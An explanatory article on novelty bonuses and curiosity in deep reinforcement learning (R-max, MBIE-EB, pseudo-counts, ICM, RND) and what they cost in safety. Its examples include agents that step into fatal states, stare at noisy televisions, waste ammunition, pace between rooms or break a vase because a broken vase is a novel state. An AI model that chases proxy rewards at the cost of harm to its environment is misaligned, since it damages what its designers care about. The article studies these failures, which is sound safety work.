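# Novelty bonuses and curiosity in deep reinforcement learning, and what they cost in safety

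## Why rewarding unfamiliar states is a form of optimism, and where the danger comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state (such as the picture on a game screen or the readings from a robot's joints), chooses an action, receives a number as its reward, and arrives in a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy or the estimates it is based on, because a game screen can show far more pictures than any table could list.

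Many such agents also receive a novelty bonus, or exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states or transitions. This reward is intrinsic because the agent computes it from its own experience, whereas extrinsic reward comes from the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) writes the total reward as $r = r^e + \eta r^i$, where $r^e$ is the extrinsic reward and $\eta$ weights the intrinsic reward $r^i$. The bonus leads the agent to places it would otherwise never reach, including some it should avoid.

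The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Training usually runs in episodes. An episode ends in a terminal state, such as when a game character dies, and a reset then returns the agent and its environment to the start. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the most natural learning problems have no reset, and that resets make learning easier because an agent that can always start again may find a good policy after a number of trials that does not grow with the number of states.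 Without resets, this is impossible in general.

### Why random exploration fails

An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will miss anything better, so it has to try actions that look worse. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. This is adequate when rewards are frequent. But suppose the agent must choose correctly between two actions twenty times in a row to get any reward, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. Choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$), and until the first success the agent has no evidence that any choice is better than another.

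The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of sparse rewards. In its first room, the agent has to climb down a ladder, go left and fetch a key for 100 points, then find its way back to a door and open it for another 300 (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Most published agents averaged close to zero on the game when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues tried a novelty bonus on it in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016).

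### Two algorithms that assume the best

Optimism is a more directed way to explore. The agent acts as if anything uncertain were as good as it could plausibly be. It then either collects the reward or finds that its estimate was too high and corrects it. A pessimistic agent assumes that anything uncertain is as bad as it could plausibly be, so it stays with what it already knows.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses optimism in nearly its plainest form. The agent keeps a model of the environment that includes one fictitious state, where every action yields the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, forever. At the start, the model assumes that every action in every real state also yields $R_{\max}$ and leads to the fictitious state. The agent computes the best plan in this model, follows it for a fixed number of steps $T$, and records what happens. The first time it tries an action in a state,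 it replaces the assumed reward with the observed one. It keeps the assumed destination until it has tried that action in that state a large number of times, when it marks the state-action pair as known and uses the observed transition frequencies instead.

The proof relies on the fact that a plan that is optimal in the fictitious model either earns close to the best possible reward in the real environment or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair. Exploration has to end because the number of pairs is finite, and Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the number of steps before near-optimal reward grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But even for ten states, a plan length of ten, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, their formula requires 64 billion trials of each pair before it counts as known. That figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a working program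 would use a far smaller one.

Researchers used optimism before the proof existed. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that textbooks had treated it as an ad hoc trick, and they list Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 curiosity-driven exploration among the algorithms that had relied on it.

R-max draws a hard line between known and unknown. The algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman introduced, lets the optimism shrink gradually. For each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, the agent keeps a count $n(s,a)$ of how often it has taken that action there, the average reward $\hat R(s,a)$, and the observed frequencies $\hat T(s'|s,a)$ of the next states. It then solves

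$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

and takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$. The first two terms are the ordinary estimate of what the action is worth: the reward now, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The last term is the bonus. A pair that the agent has never tried starts at the ceiling, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

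The square root has a statistical origin. An average of $n$ independent samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a bonus of that shape can cover the error in the estimate, provided $\beta$ is big enough. Strehl and Littman work out how big:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)}{2}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the maximum number of trials the agent records for each state-action pair, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the designer will accept. With this $\beta$, the estimate $\tilde Q$ stays at or above the true optimal value, for all pairs and at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. This guarantee requires a lot of optimism. With 100 states, 4 actions, $m = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta$ is about 288, even though no single reward exceeds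 1.

### What the deep-learning versions leave out

Exploration bonuses are easy to copy because they only require adding a number to the reward and solving the problem as before. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs* credits this simple structure for their adoption in deep reinforcement learning. The justification for using them did not carry over as well.

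Visit counts are of little use in a large environment, because the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which are estimated from a density model. They kept the square-root shape but set $\beta$ to 0.05 after "a coarse parameter sweep", meaning that they tried several values and kept the one that played well. The 0.05 and the 288 belong to different problems, so the ratio between them matters less than how each was chosen. The 288 comes from a confidence bound, which guarantees that the bonus covers the agent's error. Without that guarantee, an agent using 0.05 may be too optimistic about one state and not optimistic enough about the next.

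The rate at which a bonus fades matters too. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that any bonus which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ loses the kind of guarantee that MBIE-EB has. Their counterexample needs only two slot machines, one with a random payoff and one with a fixed payoff that is slightly worse on average. A few unlucky pulls make the random machine look bad, the bonus fades before the agent has reason to go back, and the agent settles on the worse machine for good. (A bonus that shrinks like $1/n$ has a weaker guarantee of its own, which compares the agent with an ideal Bayesian learner and not with the best policy.)

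Other bonuses may not fade. Caron and colleagues warn that where transitions are noisy, some intrinsic bonuses keep rewarding the agent for states it already understands. They attribute this to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness and remains. A bonus that persists also changes the task, since the agent is maximising something other than the reward its designer specified.

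The deep versions are therefore heuristics, though they often explore far better than epsilon-greedy. People judge them by their results on benchmarks, which are usually games with resets.

### Two doors

Even if all of these defects were repaired, the bonus would still ignore whether a new state is dangerous, which is the defect that matters most for safety. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors it has never opened, one leading to a storeroom and the other to a fatal drop. The count is zero for both, so both start with the same value, and after one visit each they earn the same bonus, $\beta$. The bonus $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ depends on the number of visits, $n$, and not on what is behind the door. Reducing it to a tenth of that first value takes 100 visits, because the square root of 100 is 10, and this means some walking at the storeroom but 100 falls at the other door.

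The agent may well give up on the drop sooner, because it chooses by the whole estimated value, not just the bonus. Each fall adds a reward of zero to the average, and if the episode ends there, no later rewards add to the estimate. The drop's estimated value is then just $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, and the agent turns away once the storeroom's value is higher. With the $\beta$ of 288 from above, and ignoring the storeroom's own bonus, this takes nine falls if the storeroom is worth 100, the maximum possible value, and 830 if it is worth 10. A penalty for falling would lower both numbers, but the agent would still have to fall to discover it. R-max does no better, because after the first fall its model contains the true reward for stepping through the door but still treats the step as leading to the fictitious paradise until the required trials are complete.

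*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five practical research problems about accidents, argues that common exploration methods ignore danger. Epsilon-greedy picks actions at random and R-max views untried actions optimistically, so they "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a lower score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. The paper also suggests that methods which follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than random ones, because a consistently bad plan goes further than scattered bad actions. It offers no experiments to support this. It gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A tiny amount of prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer, but an agent that has tried neither would give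 both purchases the same novelty bonus.

### What resets hide

Algorithms with such strong proofs can still walk off ledges. Strehl and Littman's theorem limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best possible policy from the agent's current state. Once the agent has fallen, every policy is worth zero, so none of its later steps count as mistakes. The theorem therefore holds even when the agent is ruined, and it gives no assurance that the agent will avoid ruin.

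Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledged this limit, writing that their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other. Researchers call this property ergodicity, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent's prospects are poor without it. A game with resets has this property because death returns the agent to the start.

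An agent in the physical world usually cannot start again after getting stuck. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) tested how this affects exploration by simulating a rover on a patch of Mars two kilometres by one, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With a novelty bonus and no safety constraint, it promptly got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. When the same explorer was restricted to plans that left it able to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.98, the reduction was 7,680. With the required probability at 0.70, it was 35,975. A safety constraint can therefore help such an agent explore more, though an overly strict one greatly reduces the benefit. The Mars result covers a single site, but safe explorers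 had the same advantage across many randomly generated grid worlds.

Averages over many lives can hide the problem even from someone looking for it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for every time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a designer who restarts the robot after every trip will conclude that the direct route is worth the risk. But a robot with only one life will make an average of 99 deliveries by the direct route before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

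### Fatal states, distracting states and irreversible change

A fall is only one way a novelty bonus can lead to harm. It is an example of a fatal state, which ends the agent's ability to act or to reach any other state. A rover that is destroyed is in a fatal state, and so is one that still works but can no longer leave a crater. A dead end is a state that is not yet fatal but makes a fatal one unavoidable, such as when the rover has gone over an edge but has not landed. The bonus contributes to the harm by making a first visit to these states attractive, and resetting the agent contributes by allowing it to visit them again.

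Distracting states waste the agent's time but do no damage. They keep attracting the agent because they keep looking new. The usual example is a television showing static, which gives the noisy-TV problem its name. An agent that earns a bonus for whatever it fails to predict can stand in front of the screen indefinitely. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a maze from the shooting game *Doom*, in which random noise in the picture keeps the agent in one room. A reset does not help much, because the static is just as unpredictable in the next episode.

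Exploration can irreversibly damage the environment without harming the agent. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. A novelty bonus can give the robot a reason to break the vase, since a room with a broken vase is a state it has never seen. In a simulator, the vase is restored at the next reset, and a score that measures only whether the box arrived will not reflect the damage.

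## Pseudo-counts: visit counts for states that never repeat exactly

An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and a table of visit counts treats two screens as different states if a single pixel differs. In *Freeway*, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. If the chicken reached the far side a thousand times with the cars arranged differently each time, the table would hold a thousand states with one visit each. Every arrival would earn the full first-visit bonus, so the agent couldn't use the bonus to distinguish new places from ones it had already visited.

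A useful count has to generalise, so that visiting one state also raises the count for states that look similar. Bellemare and colleagues derived such a count from a density model, which learns from the agent's past screens and assigns a probability to any screen, including new ones.

The change in a screen's probability after the model trains on it once more is a better clue to familiarity than the probability itself. An agent that has visited a million states a thousand times each knows all of them well, yet the model gives each one a probability of only one in a million. The change in probability is large the second time the model sees a screen and shrinks to almost nothing by the thousandth.

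### Turning a probability into a count

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model assigns to a screen now, and $\rho'$ the probability it would assign immediately after training on that screen one more time. Bellemare and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it had seen the screen $\hat N$ times out of a total of $\hat n$. One more sight should then add one to both numbers:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

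The first equation gives $\hat N = \rho\,\hat n$. Putting that into the second gives $\rho'(\hat n + 1) = \rho\,\hat n + 1$, which rearranges to $\hat n(\rho' - \rho) = 1 - \rho'$. So

$$\hat n = \frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

and $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. Suppose one more sight raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The total is then 0.97/0.01 = 97, and the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 97 = 1.94. (As a check, 2.94/98 is 0.03.) If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196 out of 9,799. The starting probability is the same in both cases, but the count is a hundred times higher because the model had less left to learn.

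When the density model is a table of observed frequencies, the formula returns the true count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies it to a model with four possible observations that starts as if it had already seen each one once, and gets the true count plus one. If the probability of a screen does not change after the model trains on it, the pseudo-count is infinite, so a model that has stopped learning makes everything look thoroughly explored. If the probability falls, the pseudo-count is negative, so Bellemare and colleagues require a model whose probability for a screen never falls after training on it.

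The bonus for reaching a screen is then

$$r^i = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite, at 0.5, when the pseudo-count is zero. The bonus is about 0.036 at a pseudo-count of 1.94 and about 0.0036 at 196. It depends only on the screen, whereas MBIE-EB counts pairs of states and actions.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway* with an agent that waited for 250,000 frames, walked upward for the next 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing, and on average it grew in proportion to the real count. By the end, the agent had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two correctly, but both were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them was wrong. The pseudo-count for the top also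 rose slightly during the second wait, while the agent stayed at the bottom, because the two kinds of screen share features.

### Fifteen rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*

The Atari experiments used a simple density model, which Bellemare and colleagues chose over better image models because it learns extremely fast. It takes a shrunken copy of the screen, 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, and uses an algorithm called context tree switching (CTS) to predict each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left. It then multiplies the 1,764 pixel probabilities to get the probability of the screen.

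They added the bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. A quarter of the time, the emulator ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising one exact sequence of moves. They tracked which rooms the agent reached by reading its location from the game's memory, which the agent could not see. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and the agent without it had visited two. The average score with the bonus over five trials was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. One run reached 6,600.

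*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) summarises this result as 15 rooms and a best return of 6,600, and notes that agents without special exploration methods can reliably average about 2,500. The original control is a fairer baseline than those agents, and it showed 15 rooms explored with the bonus against two without it. The gap of some 4,000 points between the two returns is a less fair measure of the bonus because it compares a single best run with an average, and the 2,500 comes from 2018 agents with newer learning algorithms.

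The result also depended on training the DQN agent partly on Monte Carlo returns, the rewards it actually went on to collect, instead of entirely on its own estimate of what would follow. Without them, the agent still explored more than the control, but its performance quickly deteriorated. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the bonus and the Monte Carlo returns separately and together, using a newer density model. On the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but an agent with both learned rapidly. Their explanation is that the agent has to learn from the bonus before it fades.

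The results also depended on whether losing a life ended the episode. The player has several lives, and in the main experiments the episode continued when the agent lost one. Bellemare and colleagues report anecdotally that A3C, a second learning algorithm they combined with the bonus, averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames when the episode continued after a lost life, and 143 when it ended. The agent therefore scored higher when dying cut off less of its future reward. Neither the score nor the number of rooms includes a penalty for lost lives.

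### Hash codes and neural density models

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, used a hash function instead of a separate density model. The function turned each state into a short code. They counted how often each code appeared and gave the agent a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for a code seen $n$ times. Their simplest hash multiplies the state by $k$ rows of random numbers and keeps only the sign of each result, so similar states tend to share a code. A larger $k$ separates states more finely.

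The choice of code made a large difference. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, hashing the raw pixels scored 0, hashing a code learned by a neural network scored 75, and hashing a hand-designed summary of where objects are on the screen scored 238. On *Frostbite*, even hashing the raw pixels raised the score to 4,683, from 2,869 without a bonus. None of the hashes came near the 3,439 that pseudo-counts had reached on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Tang and colleagues attribute part of that gap to their learning algorithm, which does not reuse old experience.

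Choosing how finely to divide the states is still a problem. *SUN* (2026) estimates counts from the number of past states within a chosen radius, and finds that too small a radius leaves almost every state with a count of one, as in the original table. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with fixed grids, which easily put neighbouring states into different cells.

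Ostrovski and colleagues kept the pseudo-count formula but replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images more accurately. Their agent's best score during training beat the CTS version's in 52 of 57 Atari games, though on *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored only 2,514 to the CTS version's 3,706. The network does not meet all of the formula's requirements. Training on a screen sometimes overshoots and makes that screen less probable. Ostrovski and colleagues treat these cases as no change in probability, so the agent receives no bonus.

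PixelCNN also trained best with a constant learning rate, so it keeps adjusting to recent experience and the novelty bonus never disappears completely. The agent routinely went back to one side of a room containing a torch, which earned it no points. Ostrovski and colleagues regard the lasting bonuses as an unexpected benefit, because they serve as milestones that the agent learns to return to. But the agent was also collecting a novelty bonus for a place it had already seen many times.

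Researchers now use the same idea to train language models. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) prioritizes training on the chains of reasoning with the lowest average pseudo-count, which pass through decisions the model has rarely explored. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) adapts count-based exploration to the variety of states within a single chain.

### Several bonuses on one agent

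By 2019 researchers had claimed many record scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but their agents differed in learning algorithm, training time and settings as well as in bonus. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested four bonuses on the same agent, a stronger descendant of DQN called Rainbow. Two were pseudo-counts, from CTS and from PixelCNN, and two were based on prediction error. One of the prediction-error bonuses was RND (random network distillation), which uses one network's error in imitating another as the bonus. They tuned every bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained each version for 200 million frames and averaged over five runs.

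On that game the bonuses clearly helped. Epsilon-greedy performed poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often more. The three-year-old CTS pseudo-count reached about 5,000, matching the newer methods and beating its own 2016 score. Taïga and colleagues credit that improvement mostly to the stronger underlying agent.

The gains did not carry over to other games. On five of the six hard exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and on *Gravitar* epsilon-greedy beat them by a significant margin. Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on these games may have come from better learning algorithms rather than the bonuses. On another set of five games, four of them easy to explore, the pseudo-count agent did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*. The two prediction-error bonuses matched epsilon-greedy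 on this set.

The re-test put some of the methods at a disadvantage. A bonus tuned on one game may need a different weight on another, and Taïga and colleagues left out techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with RND. Burda and colleagues' own runs lasted nearly two billion frames and averaged 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Still, the re-test is good evidence that success on this one game is a poor guide to how well a bonus explores elsewhere. The same problem applies to an agent in an unfamiliar environment, where nobody has tuned its bonus.

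### What the density model treats as familiar

An agent that counts exact states gives an unopened door the same bonus whether it leads to a storeroom or a fatal drop. Pseudo-counts can produce different bonuses for the two, but the difference depends on how the places look, not on what happens there.

Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, show that a density model implicitly groups states. If the model always assigns two states similar probabilities, and those probabilities change in similar ways, the states have similar pseudo-counts. A state's pseudo-count can therefore rise while the agent visits only other states in its group.

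Suppose the model treats ten floor tiles as identical, and the agent has spent 50 of its first 100 steps on them. The model gives each tile a probability of 50/1,000, or 0.05, and seeing one of them again would raise this to 51/1,010, or about 0.0505. The formula then gives every tile a pseudo-count of about 96, even tiles the agent has never stepped on. If an unvisited tile is a trapdoor, its bonus is about 0.005, a hundredth of the bonus for a state with a count of zero. The pseudo-count of 96 is also too high, since the agent has visited the whole group only 50 times. The 2018 paper derives a corrected formula that would return 50, but it would still give that count to every tile, including the trapdoor.

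A small bonus on a trapdoor gives the agent little reason to seek it out but no reason to avoid it, so the agent will cross it as readily as any other tile. A harmless tile with an unusual pattern earns a large bonus and attracts repeated visits. The preprocessing for CTS makes such confusions likely, because it averages about 19 original pixels into each pixel of the shrunken screen. It also removes colour, so a red warning light and a green light of the same brightness come out identical.

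Grouping states can also make exploration fail. In a grid world of nine rooms, Taïga, Courville and Bellemare used a density model that gave every position in a room the same probability. The bonus encouraged the agent to move between rooms but didn't guide its movement within a room, and the agent failed completely unless it took enough random actions. They conclude that pseudo-count methods "can fail dramatically" when they are incompatible with the environment.

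Harmful experiences do not correct the grouping, because the density model trains only on what the agent sees, not on rewards or penalties. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes this objection more generally, arguing that a density-based bonus can work well only if the model happens to generalise in a way that suits the task, which it does not learn from the task. After a hundred falls, the agent may have learned to avoid the trapdoor, if its value estimates distinguish it from the other tiles, but the density model has only received a hundred more images of floor. Bellemare and colleagues had left this problem open in 2016, writing that they "did not address the question of *where* the generalization comes from".

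A more discerning density model would not make the bonus safer. If it could tell the trapdoor from the other tiles, the trapdoor's pseudo-count would start near zero and its bonus near 0.5. Tang and colleagues note that, in their method, a deep agent receives the bonus only after it has reached a new state, whereas MBIE-EB assigns a high value to untried actions in advance. The first fall would therefore be partly accidental, but in a game with resets the bonus would then lead the agent to fall again. Without resets, the agent can fall only once, and the risk is that it has already learned from harmless places that unusual-looking ones give large bonuses, and so heads for the trapdoor.

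## Prediction-error curiosity and the attraction of noise

Prediction-error curiosity measures how well the agent can predict the results of its actions, whereas a pseudo-count measures how familiar a screen looks. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action, and its bonus is the model's error. An agent that pulls a new lever earns a large bonus at first, and almost nothing once the model can predict what the lever does.

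Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of this idea in 1991. According to the RND paper by Burda and colleagues, one version rewarded the agent for the error in its predictions and the other for how much its predictions improved. The difference matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin, and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. An agent that has learned to predict 0.5 therefore keeps earning a bonus for error, but earns nothing for improvement because its predictions can't get any better.

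Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with the television version of this problem in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They still used prediction error because they knew of no practical way to measure improvement in the predictions, but they tried to remove the noise before predicting.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting raw pixels is a poor basis for curiosity. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict where each leaf goes, so it will stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. They distinguish between things the agent can control, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by somebody else), and things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. A good set of features would describe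 the first two kinds and leave out the third.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns its features by guessing actions. An encoder, $\phi$, compresses each observation into 288 numbers. An inverse model then takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them:

$$\hat a_t = g\big(\phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The encoder and the inverse model train together to make these guesses accurate, so the encoder keeps information that helps identify the action. When the agent turns left, the walls slide to the right across its view, so the features have to record where the walls are. The leaves move regardless of what the agent does, so training does not push the encoder to record them.

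A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the bonus is its squared error, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

$$\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) = f\big(\phi(s_t), a_t\big), \qquad r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The forward model trains on the same error, so the bonus for a predictable event shrinks as the agent repeats it. Pathak and colleagues train all the parts at once, with 80% of the weight on guessing actions and 20% on predicting features. Guessing actions keeps the features informative, because an encoder trained only to make prediction easy could give every observation the same features, making the error zero everywhere.

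"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested its Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in a nine-room maze from *Doom*, where the agent's only reward was for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. When white static covered 40% of its view, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled with the static, though it had managed the same maze without it.

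The module is best at removing this kind of noise, since the static changed regardless of what the agent did. Its features do not remove randomness that the agent triggers. If a button switches a television to a random picture, the change of picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. The inverse model can detect this change only if the encoder gives different pictures different features, and the forward model can't predict which picture will come next.

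The encoder can also discard too much. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features learned this way may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include an oncoming vehicle, but its movements may be no more useful for inferring the agent's last action than the movements of the leaves.

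### Experiments with televisions and a gun

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and did not see the noisy-TV problem in any of the games. They therefore tested for it in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's features and with features from a fixed random network, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently in long enough runs.

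Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) found this problem by accident in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. They trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes from DMLab, a standard research simulator whose usual set of actions includes firing a gun. The ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. In a test with no task reward, where agents were scored on how much of the maze they covered, the ICM agent scored 72, while an agent with the same learning algorithm and no curiosity scored 191. Removing the gun raised the scores only slightly, to 87 and 217. After watching videos, the researchers suspected that the ICM agent was now standing close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

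They also put a television in the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In a maze where each visit to a distant goal was worth 10 points, ICM had helped slightly before the television was added, averaging 11.2 points against 8.6 for the agent without curiosity. When the agent could use an extra action to switch the television between three pictures of animals, ICM averaged 3.8 and the agent without curiosity 6.5. With static that the agent did not control, the scores were 6.0 and 8.7. ICM's features should have removed that static, so the protection that Pathak and colleagues found in *Doom* does not seem reliable.

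The television also did damage unrelated to curiosity, because covering a quarter of the view makes navigation harder for any agent. In an easier maze, the same three-picture television reduced the ICM agent's score from 23.8 to 10.0 and the other agent's from 27.0 to 11.5.

Savinov and colleagues' own method gives a bonus only for observations more than a few steps from those in the agent's memory of the episode. A new television channel is one step from the old one, so it earns no bonus. This agent scored 475 for coverage and 24.7 points in the harder maze. The televisions still reduced its score to between 7.4 and 13.8 points.

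### The agent that paced between two rooms

In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues found the noisy-TV problem in ordinary Atari games. They compared their RND agent with one that differed only in what its predictor network had to predict. RND's predictor is given an observation and imitates a fixed random network's output on it, so there is always a single right answer. The other agent's predictor had to use the current observation and action to predict the random network's output on the next observation. The resulting bonus is based on dynamics error, like ICM's, but uses random features.

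The games used sticky actions, as in the pseudo-count experiments, so the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent at the edge of a room therefore could not tell whether one more step would take it into the next room, and the two outcomes look completely different. By the end of training, the dynamics-error agent was going back and forth between two rooms.

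In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the dynamics-error agent averaged 400 points, the value of the key and one door in the first room. The RND agent averaged 8,152, and an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497. In *Private Eye*, where Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour, the scores were 33 for dynamics error, 8,666 for RND and 105 for no bonus. But in *Venture* the dynamics-error agent scored 1,712, close to RND's 1,859, while the agent without a bonus scored nothing. Prediction error can therefore raise scores in one game and lower them in another, depending on where the randomness is.

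### Remedies and how well they work

A good remedy would give the agent no bonus for tossing the coin once it has learned the coin's odds. Researchers have tried four main ways to do this.

Schmidhuber's other proposal from 1991 was to reward **learning progress**, the improvement in the agent's predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures this with fairly little computation. The agent updates its prediction model at regular intervals. A second network learns to estimate the previous version's expected error in each situation, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For the coin, the two errors are the same and the bonus is zero. Under conditions that include independent, normally distributed noise, the paper proves that the bonus is at least proportional to the information the agent gains, and that one is zero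 exactly when the other is. The theorem doesn't show that the relationship is monotone, although the paper calls it that, so a larger bonus need not mean that the agent has learned more.

**Ensemble disagreement** uses several prediction models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta rewarded the agent for reaching places where the models' predictions differ, and used the method to train a real robot to interact with objects. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains why the bonus fades. The models start from different random settings and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about anything new, but they converge as they train on it, and all end up predicting 0.5 for the coin. Extra models can add many parameters. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020)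 reports 26.47 million parameters for the ensemble and 2.65 million for ICM's dynamics model. *Planning to Explore* kept the overhead low by using small models.

**Bayesian surprise** rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type, which measure information gained about the rules of the environment, shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough of those rules. The earliest deep version, VIME, compares the agent's beliefs about its neural network's weights before and after each update, which takes a lot of computation. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) avoids these updates by having the model form a belief about a hidden variable that describes the next state. The bonus is the change in this belief when the agent sees that state. The proof does not obviously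 cover this version, so the case for it rests on experimental results. The hidden variable is supposed to contain everything needed to generate the next state, and if it recorded the result of a coin toss, the belief would change on every toss and the agent would keep earning a bonus.

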